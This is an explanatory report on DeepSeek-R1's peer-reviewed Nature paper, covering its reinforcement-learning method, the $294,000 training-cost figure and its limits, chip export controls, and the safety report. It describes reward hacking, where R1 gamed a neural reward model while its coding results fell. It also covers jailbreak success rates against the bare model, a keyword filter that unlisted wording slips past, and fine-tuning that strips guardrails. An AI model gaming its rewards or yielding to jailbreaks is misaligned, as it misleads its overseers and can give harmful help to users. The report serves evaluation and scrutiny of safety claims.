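# DeepSeek-R1's peer-reviewed Nature paper and its cost and safety disclosures

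## The model, the January preprint and the reviewed paper

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most with mathematics, programming and science. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of how DeepSeek built the model, appeared in the journal Nature on 17 September 2025. Commercial language models rarely go through peer review. The paper's supplement puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000 and reports safety tests. In replies to the referees, DeepSeek denied having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

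R1 drew attention because it was good, cheap and open. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and listed a price of $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it, and its licence allows commercial use. US share prices plunged after the release, and by September users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

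The reported scores broadly supported the claim of parity with OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint, gives R1 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, against 79.2% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, R1 trailed o1 by 71.5% to 75.7%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so the two models' scores come from different laboratories. DeepSeek moved on from R1 to its V4 series in 2026.

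The release note linked to a technical report, which DeepSeek posted on 22 January as a preprint, before any journal had reviewed it. The preprint covered the training stages, the benchmark scores and two approaches that had failed. It left out what the training had cost and how R1 responded to harmful requests. It also gave little detail about the data. It mentioned "thousands" of one kind of example and about 800,000 of another, but not how many problems the reinforcement learning used, or of what sort. Safety came up mostly in passing. DeepSeek mentioned a reward for harmlessness, for instance, and said R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese factual quiz, instead of over 70%, because safety training had made it refuse some questions.

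### R1-Zero and the group-based reward

DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-Zero from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first showing it any worked solutions. A short template required the model to write its reasoning before its final answer, which a program then checked. In mathematics, the reward was 1 for a final answer that matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the code had to pass hidden tests. A separate reward enforced the format. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts this method, which relies on answers a machine can check, with training on subjective human preferences. Guo and colleagues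 excluded mathematical proofs because a machine could not easily check them.

DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. This happened when DeepSeek used such a network to reward helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell.

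The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question with one another. If answer *i* earns the reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers to one problem and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer has −1. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If only one of the four had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each wrong answer about −0.58, so a correct answer has more influence on training when correct answers are rare.

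The algorithm keeps the updates small in two ways. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it, and clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a reference copy, which DeepSeek periodically replaced with the latest version.

An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This network takes a lot of memory, and the reward is hard to predict when a long solution may change approach partway through. Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with its usual setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage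 is that it needs less memory and tuning.

If all four answers fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The method can therefore only strengthen solutions that the model already produces sometimes. DeepSeek gives the group size as 16 in its revised preprint of January 2026. At that size, a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time yields at least one correct answer in about 93% of groups, compared with under 2% for a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries.

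The 15.6% is R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 at the start of its training, so the base model was already capable. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of mathematics and code in its training data, which exposed it to much written-out reasoning. A smaller base model from the Qwen family, with 32 billion parameters, did less well, scoring 47.0% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. The same base model reached 72.6% through distillation, which meant training it on R1's outputs.

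R1-Zero itself rose to 71.0% in the January preprint. The reviewed version gives 77.9%, while R1's score stayed at 79.8%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were often correct and unpleasant to read, and they mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four steps:

1. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems several times over and kept the solutions that were correct and legible. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, reworked them into a readable style. The base model then learned to imitate these "cold start" examples, a procedure known as supervised fine-tuning.
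2. The fine-tuned model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as R1-Zero had. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, and accepted a slight loss of performance in return.
3. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write new solutions and kept about 600,000 samples. It added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's own training data. Then it went back to the base model and fine-tuned it afresh on the whole collection.
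4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards for reasoning with two neural reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

R1 thus learned R1-Zero's reasoning through data and shares none of R1-Zero's later training directly. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the 804,745 fine-tuning samples. Most samples consist of a single question and answer, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may limit R1 in longer conversations. The extra steps did not improve every result. In the supplement, R1-Zero scores 75.8% on GPQA Diamond and R1 scores 71.5%.

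### What the referees did

Nature Asia cites the paper as Nature, volume 645, pages 633 to 638. Eight referees reviewed the manuscript, and Nature published their reports and the authors' replies alongside the paper.

A referee is an outside expert whom a journal's editor asks to review a manuscript. Referees point out gaps, request further tests and object to claims that go beyond the evidence. The authors respond and revise, sometimes over several rounds, and the editor decides whether to publish. AI companies usually describe a new model in their own document, often called a model card. The company chooses the tests and the wording, and any outsiders it invites to contribute can't require it to answer their questions before it publishes.

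Science News calls DeepSeek's willingness to submit to such scrutiny rare for an AI company. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, told Scientific American that it was a welcome precedent because it is very hard to judge whether a system poses risks without this kind of openness.

Referees do not normally repeat the work they review, least of all a training run on 512 graphics processors. Any referee or reader can rerun R1's benchmarks because the weights are public. The training data are not public, so the referees had to rely largely on DeepSeek's description of them.

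### What changed between January and September

That description became much fuller. The supplement lists the problems used in reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 17,000 in programming, plus 66,000 general prompts for R1. The text mentions a further 8,000 bug-fixing tasks that do not seem to be in the data table. The supplement also contains the cost table, a safety report and an account of how DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of the training data.

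A model that has seen a test question during training may recall the answer instead of working it out, so Guo and colleagues removed any training text that shared ten consecutive tokens with a test question or its solution. They removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later training stages, they took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023.

The Nature paper acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrases, so benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. The same caution arguably applies to R1's best-known score, on AIME 2024, because that competition took place early in the year and the base model's knowledge runs to July 2024. The supplement's results on more recent competitions are a useful second check.

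Scientific American reports that the referees also got DeepSeek to tone down language describing the model in human terms. In January the company had highlighted an "aha moment" as a sign of the model's growing reasoning abilities. Partway through some algebra, an unfinished version of R1-Zero wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

Guo and colleagues are more sober in the supplement, at least about R1. They explain that R1 tends to reason in the first person because DeepSeek wanted it to, for "primarily product-driven" reasons, as users find such reasoning more intuitive and engaging. Annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote further examples to match, and people checked the results. One mathematics sample used for fine-tuning begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The authors acknowledge that the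 style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and they attribute the vivid reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence.

The disclosure about the rewritten examples is unusually frank for a company describing its own product, but it doesn't explain everything. R1-Zero never saw those examples and usually writes "we" or avoids the first person, yet the "aha" passage has an "I" in it. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and spiked after step 8,000. No annotator added those words, so the habit of stopping to re-examine a step seems to come from the base model and the reward, while R1's chatty voice is largely a design decision. The revision also kept some of the grand language, including a supplement chapter titled "Self-Evolution of DeepSeek-R1-Zero".

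On 4 January 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preprint with a revised version that includes much of the supplement, often word for word. The new appendices include the table of reinforcement learning problems, the breakdown of the fine-tuning samples, the cost table, the contamination checks with their caveat, and the passage on unwarranted trust. The revised text also refers readers to a safety report in the appendix. Old links to *DeepSeek-R1* now open this version by default, so readers have to open the first version to see how little DeepSeek disclosed in January 2025.

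## What the $294,000 counts

The $294,000 is what DeepSeek would have paid to rent the chips for the last part of R1's training. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company counted the GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) used on Nvidia's H800 chips and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The total excludes the base model, which DeepSeek had priced at the same rate nine months earlier in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

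| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Disclosed in September 2025** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| **Both together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

### From chips and hours to dollars

Anyone can redo the sum. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, which makes 101,376 GPU-hours. R1 then occupied the same 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 40,960 GPU-hours. Adding 5,000 for the fine-tuning data gives 147,336 GPU-hours, or $294,672 at $2 each. The table has $294,000 because DeepSeek rounded the hours first. (The supplement writes the number of chips as "64*8", which some reposts of the news turned into 648.)

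DeepSeek slightly misstates R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four days are 96 hours, which would bring the total to about $311,000. The costs in the table match 80 hours.

More than two thirds of the $294,000 went on training R1-Zero. That cost belongs in the total because R1 learned from data that DeepSeek generated with R1-Zero. A Reuters report carried by CTV News mentioned only the 80 hours spent training R1 itself on 512 GPUs, which come to about $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

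DeepSeek did not divide R1's 41,000 GPU-hours between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning was probably a small part. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI computing trends, guessed that the 800,000 fine-tuning samples averaged 8,000 tokens, or 6.4 billion in total. Pre-training the base model took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, two passes through the samples would take about 2,300 GPU-hours and cost less than $5,000.

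### The cost of the whole model

DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours to pre-train, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 to turn the base model into a chat model. With R1's reasoning training included, the total cost is about $5.9 million, of which the newly disclosed $294,000 is 5%.

The sum is slightly too high because R1 starts from the base model, not the chat model. The two budgets are also hard to separate completely, because DeepSeek trained the chat model partly on outputs from an R1-series model.

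Some observers doubted the V3 figure from the start. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, published in January 2025, was "very skeptical" that 2,048 chips had been enough to train V3 from scratch. But the arithmetic favours DeepSeek. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

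Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek used a version of the H800 that can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, the chips' theoretical capacity would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, of which DeepSeek would have needed only 23%. Epoch AI thought this unspectacular and was more puzzled by how much the run had cost than by how little.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result from general scaling formulas, which predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing, at an implied price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. At that price, R1's reasoning training would have cost about $170,000. The Next Platform did not know whether $2 was the going rate in China. GPU-hours are therefore a better basis for comparison than dollars.

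### How the press reported the figure

Much of the coverage treated the last 5% of the cost as the whole. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* gives the answer as $294,000 and 512 chips. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compares the figure with a projection by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, that a new model could come to cost upwards of $100 billion. ITPro says the paper appears to have "completely shot down" his claim, though the article also mentions the extra cost of the base model. Amodei was talking about future costs, which we can learn little about from the price of adding reasoning to an existing model.

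CTV News recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. DeepSeek did that kind of work for V3. Altman's $100 million is about 340 times the $294,000 and about 17 times the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 together. The gap was probably smaller for some competing models, since Scientific American put the supposed cost of R1's rivals in the tens of millions. The magazine also made clear that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

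The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure omits V3, and cited estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, without naming their sources. Those estimates are far higher than the GPU-hours would cost at ordinary rental rates, so they may well include research or hardware purchases.

### Research and hardware outside the table

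Before training R1-Zero at full size, DeepSeek tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using Nvidia's older A100 chips. Guo and colleagues do not say how many hours this took, and the table has no entry for it. The table also omits the failed approaches described in the paper, the comparison of training algorithms, the reinforcement learning run on a Qwen model, the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and the work of the people who wrote, checked and annotated data. Training the reward models for R1's last stage has no separate entry.

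DeepSeek had been more explicit about V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments" (an ablation removes one component to see what it contributed). Such work can easily cost more than the final run. It also takes staff. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 and described alleged salary offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates, each over four times the cost of R1's reasoning training.

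Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis also put the total capital cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them, in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

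This estimate is compatible with the $294,000. Dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 gives $32,000 per GPU, servers included, so the 512 GPUs used for R1's reasoning training would cost around $16 million to buy, but the training needed them for less than 12 days. If SemiAnalysis counted correctly, the whole fleet could have supplied 147,000 GPU-hours in about three hours. A company that wants to repeat the final run can rent chips, but one that wants to discover the method needs them for much longer. So I would not call either number "the cost of R1" without saying what it covers.

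The hardware estimate is also much harder to check than the cost table. SemiAnalysis based it on its own model of the chip market and presents the GPU counts as beliefs. In January Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had withheld R1's computing figures because they would reveal more GPUs than it admitted to having. They were probably wrong about this, because DeepSeek later reported using 512 GPUs, a quarter of the cluster it had already reported for V3.

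### The chips and US export controls

DeepSeek's choice of chips attracted attention because the United States restricts their sale to China. In October 2022, the US barred Nvidia from exporting the A100 and the more powerful H100 to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. The US blocked sales of the H800 to China in 2023.

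In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls (Fortune, 2025). Patel and colleagues objected that having 50,000 Hopper GPUs is not the same as having 50,000 H100s, though their own estimate still included about 10,000 H100s, the banned chip. In June, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s were delivered before the restrictions on them took effect.

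DeepSeek's September supplement was its first acknowledgement that it owned any A100s, according to CTV News. This is weak evidence of a breach of the export controls, because High-Flyer had invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls existed. The supplement also cannot settle the dispute about H100s, because it lists the chips DeepSeek used for R1, while the US officials were talking about the chips the company possessed. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the outcome of that dispute.

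### What a referee could check

A referee could multiply chips by hours, as above, and use the supplement to check roughly whether the training described would fit into the time. In its reinforcement learning run on the Qwen model, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used each batch for 16 updates. The plots of R1-Zero's training extend to about 10,000 updates. If that run used the same settings, it needed around 625 rounds of generation, which allows 19 minutes per round over 198 hours. The longest answer allowed in the Qwen run, 32,768 tokens, would take 11 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second, the speed Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's public service. That would leave eight minutes to score the answers and update the model, which seems feasible.

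Estimating the cost from outside is less reliable. Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had put R1's reasoning training at around $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's later figure. It assumed that each update used 1,024 questions with 64 answers apiece, and warned that this was its biggest source of uncertainty. The Qwen run used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, or 128 times fewer answers per update. Correcting only for that would reduce Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero to about $8,000, far below the $202,000 in the table. Presumably R1-Zero's answers were longer than Epoch AI assumed, and the chips worked much less efficiently than in pre-training because a model has to write long answers one token at a time. Outside estimates this sensitive to their assumptions could reveal a hundredfold error in a reported cost, but probably not a twofold one.

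Checking the hours would require the cluster's job logs, which the supplement does not include. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 is a notional rent that it may never have paid. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher's account of a published critique of the Nature paper, calls for independent auditing and questions the claims of cost-efficiency. An audit of the logs could verify the hours, but it would also have to cover the earlier experiments to establish what R1 cost to develop.

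### Comparable figures since then

The closest comparison is with MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, of which 46 billion are active per token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the model's reinforcement learning stage at 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours and $530,000. That is about 1.8 times DeepSeek's total for R1-Zero and R1, which also used 512 H800s, so DeepSeek's figure no longer looks extraordinary. The guide also gives 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100s for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, but no dollar cost or separate figure for reasoning.

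Smaller projects now publish such numbers too. *KPHarness* (2026) reports at least 12,155 GPU-hours for training a game-playing model on 32 H800s with GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1. *Glasseek* (2026) reports about 1,536 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of a search agent with 9 billion parameters. At $2 an hour, these would cost roughly $24,000 and $3,000. The models and tasks differ too much from R1's to compare their efficiency, but in both projects reinforcement learning took over 80% of the recorded training time, far more than fine-tuning.

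DeepSeek now discloses less about its training costs. The introduction to its V3 report had a cost table, but the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has none, and its contents list no section on training cost. It does report that the larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, pre-training would have needed about three times as much computation as V3's. At V3's efficiency and the same $2 rent, that would cost about $16 million, but this is a loose guess because V4's design is so different. The cost of V4's reasoning training is even harder to estimate, because DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then combined them into one through distillation.

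## What the safety report tested and found

Nature's referees complained that DeepSeek's manuscript lacked safety tests and didn't estimate how easily someone could turn R1 into an unsafe model. DeepSeek responded by adding a safety report of about a dozen pages to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

For the safety report, DeepSeek tested both the bare R1 model, which is what anyone gets by downloading the weights, and its own online service, which adds an external filter called the risk control system. The results differed most for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer that it would otherwise refuse. In the jailbreak test, 85.9% of the bare model's answers were unsafe, compared with 4.3% for the filtered service.

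### Safety training and the filter

Some of R1's protection comes from its training. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model for harmlessness. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this model scored R1's whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards like this one only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

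The risk control system works outside the model, in two steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that are common in sensitive conversations.
2. If a keyword matches, the system sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 along with a list of 11 safety standards. V3 names any standards that the answer breaks, and the system uses this to decide whether to retract the conversation.

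DeepSeek printed the standards in full, so other developers can copy the second step, but it did not print the keywords. Most of the standards are the expected rules on violence, drugs, hacking and self-harm. Broader rules require answers to comply with local laws and policies, and forbid them from explaining how to bypass network restrictions or predicting a stock market crash within the next six months.

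The keyword check is a weak point because a harmful request phrased in unlisted words would never reach V3. The filter also doesn't come with the weights, which is a more basic limitation. DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar system. That helps if the developer wants a safe product, but someone who downloads R1 to get harmful answers can leave the filter out.

DeepSeek tested its own models with and without the filter, but its results for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use. It is therefore fairer to compare those models with the filtered R1. The unfiltered R1 is best compared with the unfiltered V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model.

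### Six public benchmarks

The report first gives scores on six public benchmarks, where 100 is the safest possible result. The benchmarks include SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, and XSTest, which also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions. DeepSeek took four of the six scores from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford University. DeepSeek itself ran the other two benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench.

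| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, bare | 35.0 | 96.1 | 85.9 |
| R1, filtered | 89.3 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| V3, bare | 67.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 |
| V3, filtered | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 83.3 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 84.0 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version (OpenAI) | 72.7 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 83.0 | 97.8 | 95.3 |

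The filtered R1 has a higher average than Claude, o1 and GPT-4o, while the unfiltered R1 has the lowest in the table. The two R1 averages differ only because of HarmBench, since DeepSeek gives a single R1 score on each of the other five benchmarks. All the models score close together on those five. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, had already warned that high scores among the top models might mean the tests were becoming too easy, and that no model could be called safe on the basis of their leaderboard.

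DeepSeek counted every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe response. A filter that blocked every request would score 100 on HarmBench, so readers can infer little from the 89.3 score about how useful the service remains.

Intellectual property can't be the main reason for the bare R1's weakness on HarmBench, although DeepSeek gives it as the explanation, with song lyrics as an example. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists 400 text items, 100 of them about copyright, and 110 more items that involve images. If DeepSeek used all the text items, the bare R1 failed 260 of them. At most 100 of those failures concerned copyright, so it failed at least 160 of the other 300 items (53%), which cover matters such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. DeepSeek's explanation could still hold for the filtered service, which would have failed only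 about 43 items.

HELM has its own HarmBench score for R1, which DeepSeek did not use. The score was 47 out of 100 when Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved it in November 2025. GPT-5 scored 98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92, and xAI's Grok-4 scored 40. R1's score is much closer to DeepSeek's unfiltered score than to its filtered one, so HELM probably tested R1 without the filter. If so, four of the six scores in the filtered average of 95.0 are actually for the unfiltered model.

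DeepSeek seems to have scored both GPT-4o and its own R1 more strictly than HELM did. Kaiyom and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-4o 82.9 on HarmBench, about ten points more than DeepSeek did, and R1's HELM score is twelve points higher than the one DeepSeek reported. The gap between the two models is about the same in both tests, at 36 to 38 points. The methods may differ, however. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM makes each request directly, whereas the original benchmark presents it using 16 kinds of attack. DeepSeek said it followed the official method with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, but did not say which attacks it included.

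Part of R1's low score comes from its visible reasoning. The supplement has an extra row for R1 labelled "hide cot" (chain of thought), which presumably means the judge saw only the final answer. In that row the bare model scores 58.0 instead of 35.0, so in nearly a quarter of cases the harmful material seems to have been only in the reasoning. A company can hide the reasoning from its customers, but anyone running the weights can read it.

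### DeepSeek's own questions

For a more detailed test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 categories, such as gambling, privacy violations and academic ethics. It then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. A safe answer had to engage with the question and point out the risks. DeepSeek reports that when people checked a sample, their labels matched GPT-4o's over 95% of the time.

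The next table gives the unsafe rate and the rejection rate, in percent, for these questions and for the jailbreak versions described further below.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Rejected, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, bare | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1, filtered | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3, bare | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3, filtered | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
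| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

When asked directly, R1 without the filter had the highest unsafe rate of the models tested. With the filter, its rate fell to about the level of o1 and Claude. I would not rely on the order of those three, because their rates are within 2.2 points of each other and the judge disagreed with people in up to 5% of cases.

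The filter also removed some good answers. Subtracting both rates from 100 gives the share of safe, useful answers, which was 69.2% for the bare R1 and 64.2% for the filtered one. The filter therefore removed about three good answers for every ten bad ones. Claude gave a safe answer 85.7% of the time, and its unsafe rate was only slightly higher than filtered R1's. DeepSeek acknowledges that Claude strikes a good balance. The test didn't measure how often the filter retracts ordinary, harmless conversations, because all the questions were on sensitive subjects.

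DeepSeek's reading of the results by category is misleading. It says R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour. This fits the filtered service, which had an unsafe rate of 6.6% in that category and rejected 39.1% of the questions. But the bare model's unsafe rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model, compared with 22.5% for GPT-4o and 14.1% for Claude. On harmful behaviour such as threats and privacy violations, the bare model's rate was 32.5%, also the highest.

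The overall verdict is also inconsistent. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues class the bare R1 and GPT-4o together as "relatively unsafe" on these questions. The ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1's inherent safety is "generally at a moderate level", comparable to the same version of GPT-4o. The two models' results are close when they are asked directly, at 25.2% and 22.0%, but far apart on HarmBench and under jailbreaks.

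### Fifty languages

DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages, using a language model with some human correction. It translated the whole set into widely used languages and a sample into the rest, for a total of 9,330 questions. This time it combined the results into one score, with five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer.

R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, while V3 scored 75.3% without it and 86.5% with it. Claude scored 88.3% and GPT-4o 75.2%. The scoring favors refusals, since a model that refused every question would get 80%, more than GPT-4o or the unfiltered R1.

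By the same formula, R1's results on the original Chinese and English questions would be about 73.7% without the filter and 86.0% with it. On average, R1 was about as safe in the 50 languages as in Chinese and English, its two strongest. This is reassuring, because safety training in one language may not carry over to another. Without the filter, scores ranged from 66.8% in Vietnamese to 84.1% in Urdu. DeepSeek concluded that R1 had no obvious weak languages, but the company counted a language as "high-risk" only if its score was below 60%.

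### Jailbreaks

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined the original questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The bare R1's rate of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9%, and its rejection rate fell from 5.6% to 1.9%.

Without a filter, V3's unsafe rate was 36.4%, less than half of R1's. DeepSeek says open models are more exposed because people run them without a filter, but that doesn't explain the gap between two unfiltered models. The two share a base, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards. The cause could be the reasoning training, the small amount of safety training that followed it, or R1's visible reasoning, which gives the judge more text to flag. DeepSeek did not run the experiments that would separate these causes.

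The filter cut the unsafe rate by 95% under jailbreaks but by only 66% on direct questions. Jailbreak templates are often long and conspicuous, so they probably trigger the keyword list more often, and V3 is also instructed to check for them under the first of the 11 standards. The filtered service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts, which is less of a drawback than rejecting direct questions because few people have a good reason to send a jailbreak.

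The 4.3% may not hold against a determined attacker, though. DeepSeek used a fixed set of templates and doesn't report any attempt to design attacks against the filter. An attacker would look for wording that avoids the keywords. Outsiders also can't repeat this part of the test exactly, because the safety report includes neither the keywords nor the full question set.

### What DeepSeek did not test

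The report measures whether R1 gives harmful answers, not how much those answers would help someone do harm. HarmBench, for example, counts an attempt to write malicious code as a failure even if the code doesn't work. The report doesn't test whether R1 makes it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon, or how well it can break into computer systems. It also doesn't cover loss of control, such as whether the model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* also lists "limited safety evaluations" among the paper's faults.

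The missing capability tests matter because DeepSeek itself says in the ethics statement that a jailbroken R1 can produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning makes such plans more feasible to carry out. DeepSeek does not measure how much more feasible the plans become.

The safety report doesn't fully answer the referees' question about turning R1 into an unsafe model either. Its jailbreak tests cover part of it, but people with the weights can also change the model by training it further. The ethics statement says in one sentence that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections, but it doesn't estimate the time, data or money required.

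Outside researchers had already concluded in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) that R1's guardrails were "illusory and easily removed". They found the same of other open-weight models and of commercial models that customers could fine-tune, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, so R1 was not unusual. But a company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the training data or withdraw access, whereas DeepSeek can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

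### Outside tests

The first warnings about jailbreaks came within two weeks of R1's release. On 2 February 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported that every attack in one group's test had worked. DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9%, published seven months later, largely confirms the finding.

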